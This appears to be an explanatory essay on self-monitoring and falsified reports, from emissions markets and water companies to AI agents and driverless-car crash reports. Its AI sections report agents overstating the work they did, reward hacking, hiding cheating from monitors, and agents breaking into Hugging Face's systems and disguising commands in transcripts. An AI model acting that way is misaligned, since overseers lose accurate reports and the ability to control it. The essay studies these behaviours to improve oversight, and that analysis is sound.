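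The board capped the total emissions of the plants in the market at 280 tonnes a month, and later at 170. Each permit covered one kilogram. Plants received 80% of the permits free and could buy more at auction or from one another. At the end of each period of four to six weeks, the board compared a plant's permits with its recorded emissions and charged 200 rupees for every kilogram without a permit. Permits traded at 5 to 16 rupees, so buying them was far cheaper than paying the fine. The board took the fines from each plant's deposit, which was usually 200,000 rupees. It fined two plants in the first period and closed one of them for two weeks for failing to post its deposit.

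A plant could have avoided buying permits by switching off its monitor, so the board filled gaps in the data with emissions estimates that rose as more data went missing.

| Data received during the week | Value used for the missing time |
|---|---|
| More than 95% | The plant's average for that week |
| 80–95% | Its 75th percentile for that week |
| 50–80% | Its 90th percentile for that week |
| 1–50% | Its 90th percentile over the three months before the period began |
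| Less than 1% | 8.08 kilograms an hour |

At the last rate, a plant that sent no data for a 30-day month would need permits for about 5,800 kilograms, almost six times what a typical plant emitted. This makes a broken monitor expensive, as the American rule for power plants does. Plants in the market reported more of their data than plants outside it, which had largely caught up by the end.

The rule also penalized some plants that had done nothing wrong. When the market reopened after the first Covid lockdown, 37 plants would have been short of permits because the board had assigned them high emissions while many were closed. They petitioned the board, which gave them extra permits. A regulator needs some way to correct such cases, but every exception gives operators a reason to claim that a gap in their data was harmless.

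Plants held enough permits in 99% of cases, or 97% without the extra permits. Their emissions were 20–30% lower than those of plants outside the market. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that the market made it 11% cheaper to reach a given level of emissions, because plants that could cut pollution cheaply did more of the cutting. Some of the reduction came from the cap, which turned out to be stricter than the old rules, so better monitoring doesn't explain the whole effect.

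The 20–30% figure comes from the same monitors that determined how many permits each plant needed. Only plants in the market gained from low readings, so tampering could account for part of the difference. The low permit price limited the incentive to tamper. At 10 rupees a kilogram, a typical plant that hid a fifth of its monthly 1,000 kilograms would save only 2,000 rupees a month, or less than $30. But cutting those 200 kilograms honestly would save no more, and plants apparently thought that worthwhile. Higher permit prices would make tampering more attractive, which matters because more markets are planned. *India pioneers emissions market for particulate matter* reports that Gujarat has begun setting up a second market in Ahmedabad and that Maharashtra is developing one for sulphur dioxide.

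### Ohio's automatic emails

Many operators still take samples and type in the results, so there is no instrument to connect, but software can check what they type. In late 2007 Ohio began moving its wastewater dischargers to a mandatory online system. When a plant reported a discharge above its limit, the system emailed it within 24 hours to warn that it had either broken its permit or made a typing error. The plant then had some time to correct any error, and instructions to follow if the breach was real.

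*Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance* (Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton, 2026), published by the EPA, uses data from 2005 to 2012 to compare about 1,600 plants in Ohio with about 800 in neighbouring Indiana, which had no such requirement.

| Measure | Ohio in 2005 | Change in Ohio relative to Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Required reports filed in full | 66% | Up 7 percentage points |
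| Reports showing a violation | 2.7% | Up 1 percentage point |
| Suspended solids, as a share of the limit | 59% | Down 21 to 25 percentage points |
| Biochemical oxygen demand, as a share of the limit | 45% | Down 7 to 10 percentage points, not always statistically significant |

Violations in Ohio increased only relative to Indiana. Ohio's rate fell slightly, to 2.2%, while Indiana's halved from 6.6% to 3.3%. Indiana's higher starting rate may explain some of the difference. Fuller reports may also have revealed violations that previously went unrecorded. Gray and colleagues suggest another reason: Ohio became better at choosing where to inspect. They estimate that inspections fell by 13–31% relative to Indiana at plants with few recent violations, and changed by between −5% and +17% at plants with the most. This shift is consistent with better targeting, but it also gave operators with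 clean reports less reason to fear an inspection.

The fall in pollution is harder to interpret because Gray and colleagues can't separate real improvements from corrected errors, and the emails encouraged only some corrections. An operator that mistyped 3 as 30 got an email, but one that mistyped 30 as 3 did not. Correcting only the readings that were too high would lower average reported pollution even if the water stayed the same. Such errors can be enormous. One entry in the federal data put a plant's discharge at more than 488,000 times its limit. Because of errors like this, Gray and colleagues used concentrations, which had fewer absurd values. A better system would also query surprisingly low readings.

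Gray and colleagues assumed that deliberate misreporting was rare, because employees could go to prison for it. The email would help an operator willing to take that risk, because it identifies the figure that failed and gives the operator a chance to submit another. A regulator can limit this misuse by keeping the original entry and asking for the laboratory report whenever someone changes a failing figure to a passing one.

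### How software finds suspicious data

Comparing physically related readings can expose false data. At the invented sewage works, bacteria need about 4.6 kilograms of oxygen to convert each kilogram of ammonium, measured as nitrogen. Suppose 10,000 cubic metres of sewage arrive each day with 30 milligrams of ammonium per litre, and the works reports 3 milligrams per litre in its outflow. For that report to be true, the works must remove 270 kilograms of ammonium a day, which takes about 1,240 kilograms of oxygen. If the blowers deliver 1.5 kilograms of oxygen per kilowatt-hour, they need at least 830 kilowatt-hours a day.

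Suppose the electricity company's meter shows that the blowers used only 500. They could have supplied enough oxygen for about 163 kilograms of ammonium, leaving almost 14 milligrams per litre in the outflow. The calculation is rough because bacteria absorb some ammonium as they grow and use extra oxygen to break down other waste, but the gap between 3 and 14 is large enough to justify a visit. AI can learn relationships like this from past records, including ones engineers have not expressed as formulas, and check them at thousands of sites every hour.

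Comparing one pollutant with another works in a similar way. When a boiler burns more coal, its gas flow and several of its pollutants should generally rise. If one pollutant stays flat while the others rise, either the equipment that removes it is working very well or its reading is wrong.

Developers can also train software on data from operators that have already been caught. Mei Li of the University of Oklahoma worked with China's environment ministry on such a tool and describes it in *Using AI to Identify Fraudulent Environmental Reporting*. The researchers collected 18 months of public monitoring data from more than 7,000 factories. For each factory, they calculated how much of the time the data showed one of six warning signs: abnormally high or low levels, zeros, incomplete data, unavailable data, readings above the limit, and fluctuations. An algorithm then learned which combinations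 were typical of factories on an official list of violators.

Most violators are never caught, so an algorithm trained on the list treats many dishonest factories as examples of honest ones. It also learns to recognise the kinds of cheating that inspectors already find. A factory with an old, unreliable monitor may produce more zeros and gaps than one whose monitor steadily measures diluted gas.

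The ministry inspected the five most suspicious factories. A steelworks had a hidden break in the monitor's intake, which let in air and diluted the pollutants. Two other factories had replaced their monitors just before the inspection, possibly because someone had warned them. A fourth could not explain its readings, and the fifth had recently upgraded its equipment, which reduced its pollution. Li counts four of the five as suspicious or fraudulent, but the inspectors confirmed falsification at only one.

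One confirmed case in five is weak evidence that the tool works. If 5% of factories falsified their data, inspecting five at random would catch at least one of them 23% of the time. The other three suspicious factories strengthen the result, but the ministry did not inspect a random group for comparison, so nobody knows how many such factories ordinary visits would have found. The two new monitors also suggest that a regulator has to keep its list of targets secret, however good the software is.

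The evidence is better for software that predicts ordinary violations, and Gray and colleagues review some of it. Hino and colleagues found that inspectors could have found seven times as many water violations by using a model based on each facility's industry, location and inspection history, or twice as many with realistic limits on where states could send inspectors. In a national field test by Buchsbaum and colleagues, a similar model raised the success rate of hazardous-waste inspections by almost 80%. These models are harder to evade than a fraud detector, because an operator can change its readings more easily than its industry or location.

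### From a lead to a confirmed case

Jiangxi, Xinyu's province, has built a much larger system. *精准识别数据造假、恶意排污行为 AI助力江西环境治理提"智"增效*, a Xinhua report (Cheng, 2026), describes a platform that combines more than 30 government databases, including permits, monitoring data and public complaints. By July 2026, the platform held 28 billion records and had produced 2,433 leads with AI. The province's environmental authorities handled 647 penalty cases in the first half of 2026, 41.9% more than a year earlier, and passed 48 cases to the police, up 71%.

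The accuracy of the leads can't be judged from these figures, because Cheng does not report how many of them inspectors confirmed. The 647 penalties cover all kinds of offences across the whole province, and the authorities probably found many of those offences by other means. Even if every penalty had come from a different lead, about three-quarters of the leads would have produced no penalty in those six months. Some of those leads may still have been under investigation, and others may have involved minor breaches, since the authorities waived penalties in 118 cases.

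The software could have a low confirmation rate and still be very useful for planning inspections. Suppose a province has 10,000 monitored sites, 200 of which falsify their data, and the software flags 80% of the dishonest sites and 5% of the honest ones. It would correctly flag 160 sites and wrongly flag 490, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right. But inspecting 650 sites at random would reach just 13 dishonest ones on average. The flags would still be a very bad basis for fines, because a regulator that fined every flagged site would punish about three honest operators for each dishonest one.

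Some sites also get more false alarms than others. An unusual factory, such as the only one in the province using a particular process, may keep triggering the software because its data differ from other factories' data. If an inspector has visited three times and found nothing, the regulator should record this and lower the site's score. It should also remember that an operator with a good explanation for odd readings could later use that explanation to hide false data.

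In Jiangxi, inspectors enter their findings into the platform so that developers can improve the model. This helps reduce false alarms, but if inspectors visit only flagged sites, their findings won't include the fraud that the model misses. Its confirmation rate may still rise as it gets better at finding one familiar kind of cheating. Inspecting some sites at random would provide the missing examples and an estimate of how common fraud is.

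### Data that operators make to pass

Li expects operators to start complying once they know that software can detect false data. Some probably will, but others may learn to produce more convincing false data. In the past, someone inventing a month of readings had to make the pollutants, oxygen, temperature and flow agree with one another minute by minute. A generative model trained on the plant's genuine records could do this with little effort. The operator could also use public data to build its own version of the regulator's checker, then test false records against it before submitting them.

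Screening would still limit how much such an operator could hide. Suppose the checker predicts a plant's emissions from its fuel use and raises an alarm when the reported figure is more than 20% below the prediction. An operator that knows this can report 19% less than it emits without raising the alarm, but not 90% less, as at Zibo. The limit holds only if the operator can't falsify the fuel figures too. Regulators should therefore prefer inputs from parties with no stake in the result, such as the electricity company's meter readings, the fuel supplier's invoices or satellite data. An operator has to deceive or recruit more people if the checker uses several of these sources.

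Keeping the checker's rules secret would help for a while, but operators could learn them by watching which reports led to visits. A regulator could change the rules often, or pick one of several models at random each month, but it would still need repeat measurements.

### England's water companies

England's water industry has had trouble with both measurement and reporting. Between 2010 and 2017, staff at Southern Water, which serves parts of south-east England, used advance knowledge of sampling dates to avoid bad results. At some works they arranged "artificial no-flows" by stopping the outflow or taking sewage away in tankers, so the sampler found nothing to collect and the works could not fail the test.

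Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, penalised companies whose works breached their permits, so hiding breaches saved Southern Water money. In 2019 Ofwat made the company pay £126 million for the pollution and the false reporting, of which only £3 million was a fine and the rest was rebates to customers. In 2021 a court fined it another £90 million for 6,971 illegal discharges of sewage between 2010 and 2015. The company had avoided discovery for years, so its managers may reasonably have thought they were unlikely to be caught.

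Comparing flow data with the sampling calendar could have raised the alarm. If a works is dry on 5% of days and someone samples it once a month, the chance of it being dry on six or more of the 12 sampling days is about 1 in 90,000. Long dry spells would make this more likely, but a regulator could check for those. The test can be done without AI. It needs an outflow meter whose readings the operator can't edit and a rule that someone investigates no-flows instead of counting them as compliant.

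The Environment Agency has also graded the large companies each year on measures that include how many pollution incidents they had and what share they reported themselves. The second measure is meant to reward openness, but it covers only incidents that the agency knows about. Suppose a company has 100 incidents in a year and outsiders would notice 20 of them. If it reports all 100, the agency records 100 incidents and a self-reporting rate of 100%. If it reports only those 20, before outsiders do, the agency records 20 incidents and the rate is still 100%, so the company gets a better grade by hiding the other 80.

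According to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, the agency's assessments show that companies' compliance improved on a range of measures between 2011 and 2024, although the committee calls the overall environmental picture "mixed" at best. Some of the improvement may be real, but it is hard to tell how much because the companies supply many of the figures.

By 2025 few people were defending operator self-monitoring. In June the same committee of MPs recommended that regulators get automatic access to companies' data (Envirotec, *Water sector needs root and branch reform says parliamentary committee*, 2025). In July a government-commissioned review led by Jon Cunliffe proposed a single water regulator that would work more closely with companies. The law firm Slaughter and May lists significant reform of operator self-monitoring among the review's main recommendations. The government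 accepted many of Cunliffe's proposals in its January 2026 white paper, *A New Vision for Water*.

In March, the minister responsible for water told Parliament that companies would "no longer mark their own homework on pollution incidents" (Hardy, 2026, *Water Companies*). Open Monitoring, the planned replacement for self-monitoring, should help with late reports like those LBC's reporters found in 2026. If a monitor on an overflow pipe records the start of a discharge at 2 a.m. and publishes it at once, anyone can see if the company waits three days to tell the agency.

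Publishing a measurement does not ensure that it is accurate. A company could publish an ammonium reading every 15 minutes from a probe that it had calibrated badly. In its November 2026 report, the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee therefore asked for companies' figures to be verified as well as published. It also wants clear standards for how often officials inspect, and secure funding from the industry for inspections. For repeated or serious offences, it wants faster intervention in how a company is run and a real threat of special administration (temporary control on the government's behalf), rather than ever larger fines. That makes sense for companies with heavy debts, which may be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter them.

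The committee also worries that the new regulator could become too close to the companies and start to serve their interests. Under Cunliffe's supervisory approach, officials would understand each works better, which should help them notice implausible data. But officials who work with a company's managers every month may come to accept their explanations too easily. One safeguard would be to have people outside those supervisory teams repeat measurements at the outfalls, on days they choose themselves.

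## AI agents that report on their own work

Suppose the manager of the invented sewage works asks an AI agent to read a year of calibration logs and list every probe that failed a test. The agent reports that it has read all the logs and found two failures. To check that claim, someone would have to look up which files the agent opened, and a busy manager may not bother. Testing water from the outfall would not show whether the agent had read the logs.

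### How often agents overstate what they did

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five jobs of this kind, such as auditing the security of billing software. Each model could take in all the files for a job at once, so every review was feasible. The researchers asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review, and transcripts showed which files the agents had opened. The standard for coverage was lenient, because reading a single line unique to a file counted as covering it.

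Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They disclosed the gap in only about a fifth of those incomplete reviews, claimed to have read everything in 52.8%, and did not mention the gap in the rest. The table shows the results for five of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Missed at least one file | Disclosed the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review |
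|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

A developer who counted only false statements would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the five, although it left the most gaps undisclosed. The false claims also hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

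Agents told to divide the work among subagents covered more files, but most of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Delegation also adds another report to check. In a document that Smyth and colleagues quote, Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Oil companies in Colorado similarly passed on their consultants' laboratory reports without verifying them.

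Reports from everyday use are often wrong too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had retracted when users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, a user's database was missing some tables. The agent added a routine and said it would ensure that the tables existed, but the routine discarded every instruction that would have created a table, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

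AI judges can be poor at spotting false reports of success. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested five judges on simulated customer-service tasks. When shown a false report and another run, the best judge picked the false report as more suspicious at most 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges relied on how confident the agent sounded at the end. A simple program that counted words reached 83%.

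Yang and colleagues had better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, when they told it to compare each claim with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than when they only asked it to find unfaithful claims. The two studies used different data and measures, so their scores aren't directly comparable. This kind of checker needs a full record of the work that the agent can't edit.

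### Why training can reward a false report

Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the grader has access to only part of what happened, a model can learn to raise its score without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests that its program is supposed to pass.

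If the grader relies on the agent's own account, a false report may be the easiest way to cheat. Yang and colleagues cite the case of Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learned to predict how software tools would respond to an agent. During training, the model began adding assurances of success to its predictions. An AI judge gave the predictions with assurances higher scores, although they were no more accurate.

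An obvious remedy is to withhold the reward whenever a monitor catches the agent cheating. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, modelled how this affects an agent that can work honestly, cheat overtly, cheat covertly, or report that the task can't be solved. Training makes an action more common if it earns more reward than average, much as natural selection does with traits.

Suppose a completed task earns 1 and the agent knows that this task is impossible. The monitor catches 90% of overt cheating and 30% of concealed cheating, and the penalty for being caught is 1. Cheating itself takes 0.05 off the agent's payoff, and concealing it takes off another 0.1. Overt cheating then earns 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05 on average, while concealed cheating earns 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.55.

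| Action on an impossible task | No penalty | Penalty if caught | Penalty, plus 0.6 for a true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat overtly | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Cheat in a concealed way | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Try honestly and give up | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Report that the task is impossible | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |

The agent has no reason to hide its cheating unless it is penalized for being caught. A penalty makes concealment its best option, because hiding the cheating lowers the chance of being caught by 0.6 and reduces its reward by only 0.1. The monitor then flags 30% of the agent's attempts at impossible tasks, down from 90%. The developer sees a large improvement, even though the agent still cheats on every one of these attempts.

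Concealed cheating would earn more than giving up unless a better monitor caught over 85% of it. Even then, overt cheating would earn 0.05, so the monitor would also have to catch more than 95% of overt cheating. A penalty on top of the lost reward could work with the existing monitor, but it would have to exceed 1.8 times the reward for a completed task. If the monitor also flagged 5% of honest attempts, the penalty would have to exceed 2.2 times that reward. If it flagged honest attempts as often as concealed cheating, no penalty would be large enough.

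Hochberg prefers to fix the flaw that rewards cheating, for example by scoring a program on tests the agent never sees. Both kinds of cheating then leave the agent worse off, whether or not anyone detects them. This works only for flaws the developer has found.

To find out whether an agent has stopped cheating or is hiding it, the developer can run a second monitor that it never uses in training. If this monitor catches 60% of concealed cheating, it will flag twice as many attempts as the first one. This works like a backcheck, but it will reveal nothing if the agent hides its cheating equally well from both monitors.

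### Paying for reports of failure

Another solution, shown in the last column of the table, is for the developer to give a reward of 0.6 for a true report that a task is impossible. Reporting then yields 0.05 more than concealed cheating. Regulators offer leniency to companies that disclose violations for a similar reason, though here the developer rewards the disclosure instead of reducing a penalty.

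The payment could also tempt the agent to call a solvable task impossible. If honest work costs 0.05, it earns 0.95, and an agent that knows it can solve the task won't give that up for the 0.6 payment. If honest work costs 0.42, it earns 0.58, which is less than the payment, so the developer has to check more than one report in 30 and refuse to pay for false ones. Above a cost of 0.45, concealed cheating earns more than honest work even on solvable tasks, and paying for reports can't change that.

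Checks are harder to set when the agent isn't sure whether it can solve a task. The next table shows which action gives the agent the highest expected reward, depending on how likely it thinks the task is to be impossible, if honest work reduces the reward by 0.05.

| Share of reports checked | Honest work pays best | Concealed cheating pays best | Reporting pays best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 37% | Never | Above 37% |
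| 14% | Below 42% | Never | Above 42% |
| 50% | Below 42% | 42–83% | Above 83% |
| All | Below 42% | 42–92% | Above 92% |

Checking too many reports brings back concealed cheating, because an agent gets nothing if a check shows that its good-faith report was wrong. Suppose an agent thinks a task has a 60% chance of being impossible. If the developer checks half the reports, reporting earns an average of 0.48, honest work 0.38 and cheating 0.55, so the agent does best by cheating. If the reward for true reports were 0.9, the developer could check up to two-thirds of reports without making cheating the best option. The right share of reports to check depends on how much concealed cheating the monitor misses, which the developer can't tell from the monitor's flags alone.

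Hochberg also assumes that the checks are never wrong. In practice, solving a task proves that a report was false, but failing to solve it doesn't prove that the report was true. A report about equipment is easier to check. If the agent at the sewage works reports that it couldn't calibrate a probe because the test solution had run out, someone can look in the cupboard to see whether any is left.

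The model also simplifies by assuming that the disadvantages of cheating and concealment count in training just as rewards do, that the chances of detection stay fixed, and that the agent acts alone. The agent also learns separately for each level of confidence, whereas in a real network, training on one kind of task affects behaviour on others. Hochberg therefore simulated a small network, with a reward of 1 for reports and checks on 20% of them. When the penalty and the reward for reports were introduced together, 50 of 100 runs were still stuck in concealed cheating after 8,000 updates. When the reward was introduced before the penalty, 98 of 100 runs ended in honest reports.

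Nobody has tested the model's conditions directly on a language model, and the closest data in Hochberg's paper partly conflict with the model. The data come from coding models rewarded for passing a visible test while other tests stayed hidden. Some of these models lost reward when a detector found signs of deception. In 21 of 29 runs without that penalty, the final pass rate on the visible test was more than 30 percentage points above the pass rate on all the tests. With the strongest penalty, the gap was that large in 13 of 90 runs. A small gap can also mean that the programs failed both kinds of test, but the penalties don't seem to have made the problem worse.

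### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of them. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% were among those 198. Some of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers.

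The agents also tried to alter the record of what they had done. Hochberg cites an investigation by two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, which found that the agents expected a scorer to audit their transcripts and disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The agents were wrong about the audit, and OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The incident shows that agents may tamper with records when they expect someone to check them, although, as Hochberg points out, it doesn't show that earlier penalties had taught the agents to conceal things.

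The first public report came from the victim, Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand how serious those signs were.

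OpenAI has since been making wider use of graders that credit a model for correctly reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This is similar to Hochberg's payment for true reports, and it has the same problem, which is that the reports can be hard to check. If an agent had reported that one of the 198 unsolved tasks was broken, OpenAI could not have verified the report by having another of its models try the task.

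OpenAI also leaves the training reward unchanged when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt to cheat, because penalising what they catch could teach the model to hide it. This should keep the monitors informative, but some cheating will still be rewarded unless another grader catches it.

### Training models to confess

Developers can also train models directly to admit what they have done. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers published a method of training language models to be honest through confessions, in which the model judges its own work. A month earlier, *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) had reported a simple experiment with a similar approach.

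Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. The model answered each question correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the other. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. None of the conversations involved secrets or long tasks.

Li and colleagues then gave the model four much longer tasks, each with instructions to pursue a hidden goal and keep it secret. In one, the model had to book flights for visitors but choose only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden goal, the original model always denied it, while the trained model nearly always admitted it. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of the cases where it had no such goal. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the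 task, while the original model revealed none.

The deliberate mistakes in the training data were essential. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, and not on giving the false answers, it revealed no details on any of the four tasks. It also mattered whether the admissions matched what the model believed. In another version, they used hard questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, which was correct but contradicted its belief, produced little honesty later, while training it to call them true worked much better.

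These results are encouraging, but the method did nothing to stop the model from pursuing the hidden goals. It also made the model less likely to follow the developer's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them (61% of the time, down from 72%). Some of the confessions may therefore reflect this weaker obedience, since the order to keep the goal secret also came from the developer's instructions.

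A further problem for work reports is that the trained model confessed to what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. A manager who wants to know if the agent read every log needs an account of its actions. Li and colleagues trained the model to imitate examples, so they did not test whether it would stay honest under reinforcement learning that rewarded false reports. The model could also read its hidden goals in its instructions, and it might find a goal acquired gradually in training harder to describe.

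Research on narrow training gives another reason for caution about what models say about themselves. Training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that how these models describe themselves can differ from how they behave, depending on the subject of the training.

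### How leniently models judge their own work

Even a model that isn't trying to hide anything may judge its own work poorly. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the model rated an action in a new conversation, where it was presented as a user's submission, and sometimes in the same conversation where the model had produced it.

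In one test, a model rated a working piece of code above a faulty one 99% of the time in a new conversation. This fell to 92% when it was asked to rate its own code in a follow-up message, and to 89% when it rated the code in the same reply that produced it. The model inflated its ratings mainly for code that didn't work, where an honest rating matters most. In another test, a model had followed malicious instructions hidden in a file and written insecure code. It was five times as likely to approve that code when judging it as its own earlier work.

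The cause seems to be the model's position in the conversation. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code hardly changed its ratings, and giving it more time to reason did not consistently help. Khullar and colleagues compare the effect to how people defend choices they have already made. The effect can be explained without a pay structure like Gujarat's, where auditors had clients to please.

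Developers can easily overlook this bias because they often test a monitor on a fixed set of examples that other models or people wrote, where the bias was often weak or absent. In the coding test, the score stayed at 99%, so a developer would have expected the monitor to be much more reliable than it was on its own work.

The operator can easily remedy this effect by copying the work into a new conversation and asking for a judgment there. The effect is a particular concern for confessions, which Khullar and colleagues list among the methods that imply the model is judging its own work. A confession could still be useful for facts that only the agent's own record contains, while a fresh copy of the model judges the quality of the work. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and models that are now more than a year old, so the size of the effect in long jobs with current agents is uncertain.

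### When rewarding true answers produces honest ones

A developer could try to avoid all these problems by checking an agent's answers during training and rewarding only the true ones. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) examined whether this produces an agent that also answers honestly when nobody can check. They call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is what the agent considers most likely, so even a careful agent can give an honest answer that is wrong.

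When the evaluator is always right, rewarding an agent for correct answers also rewards it for honest ones. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the ammonium is below the limit. If a correct answer scores 1, saying "below" scores 0.7 on average and saying "above" scores 0.3, so the agent does best by saying what it believes. This is still true if the laboratory gets 10% of results wrong at random, because the honest answer then scores 0.66 on average and the dishonest one 0.34.

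Predictable errors by the evaluator change which report gets the most reward. If the laboratory's results are always too low after heavy rain, the agent gets more reward by predicting those results than by giving its own estimate. Friedl and colleagues prove that when an evaluator makes errors that can be learned, every agent capable enough to get the highest reward in all conditions will report what the evaluator believes.

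Their main result applies even if the evaluator makes no errors during training. For example, the laboratory's test might be accurate for all the water it analyses in training, but read too low if the water contains a certain industrial chemical. One agent learns to report the ammonium level, and another learns to predict the laboratory's result. They give identical answers throughout training, so they earn the same reward. If a new factory then releases the chemical into the water, the first agent reports a breach, while the second reports the laboratory's falsely low figure, even if it has enough information to work out the true level.

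If a training method favours neither of two equally capable agents, it may produce either one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each is, and the honest agent might be much more likely in practice. But it does show that a method based only on behaviour can't guarantee an honest agent unless something else about the method favours one. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on methods that examine a model's internals, which could in principle tell the two agents apart.

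The proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent gives a single best guess instead of a probability. The results about highly capable agents, including the one that matches honest answers with true ones, also assume that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward. An agent that decides how to run the blowers and what ammonium level to report in a single decision does not meet that condition, because it can make its report true by changing the ammonium level in the water.

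## Companies that report on their own AI systems

The public can rarely check a company's report against the company's records, as the manager of the invented sewage works can check an AI agent's report against the agent's logs. The operator of a driverless car holds the video of its crashes, and an AI developer holds the records of how its models behaved in training and in use inside the company. Governments have made both kinds of company report some of what they know. Two AI developers have also given outside evaluators access.

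### Crash reports from driverless cars

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Its Standing General Order covers driverless cars and driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just before impact.

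A third amendment relaxed the order from 16 June 2025.

| | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update after ten days | Five days |
| Driver-assistance crash in which a car needed towing, but with no injury, airbag or pedestrian involved | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Minor crash of a driverless car | Monthly report for any property damage | Monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 |

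The longer deadline may do little harm. A company can fairly claim after one day that it has not finished reviewing the data, but it has less of an excuse after five. Dropping the towing rule is a bigger loss, because a crash can wreck a car without setting off an airbag.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but a company can ask it to withhold three items as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Readers need these items to judge whether the software was at fault. In 2025 Waymo published the accounts of its driverless crashes, while Tesla withheld those of its robotaxis in Austin. NHTSA's order also doesn't require companies to report the miles they drove, so readers can't calculate crash rates from the reports alone.

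Late reports are another problem. In August 2025 NHTSA began investigating why Tesla had filed many reports months after the crashes. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that had won permission two months earlier to charge for driverless rides in the city at all hours. The car hit the woman, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

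Cruise's first report to NHTSA described the collision but left out that the car had then dragged the pedestrian, and so did its ten-day update. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise later hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met regulators on 3 October. Staff had planned to show the video at those meetings without explaining it, but a poor internet connection interrupted it and nobody described the missing part. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them.

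California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video, but the DMV said it had seen only the part up to the first stop. On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because it considered the cars unsafe and believed the company had misrepresented the facts.

| Authority | Penalty for the incomplete reports |
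|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department, November 2024 | $500,000, under an agreement to defer prosecution for a false report |

The three fines total about $2.1 million. In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, after putting more than $10 billion into the company since 2016. GM expected this to save more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day, so the fines came to less than one day's savings. GM cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition, so the false report was not the only cause, but Cruise never resumed its driverless service.

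Suppose Cruise had expected an honest report to bring a three-month suspension, costing about $250 million at that rate. If being caught in a false report would have added only $2.1 million in fines, honesty would have been cheaper only if the chance of being caught was above 99%. If being caught would also have added six more months of suspension, costing $500 million, a one-in-three chance would have been enough. The threat of suspension therefore deters false reports far better than these fines, but only if companies that report honestly get a shorter suspension, or none, for the same crash.

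### What AI developers must report

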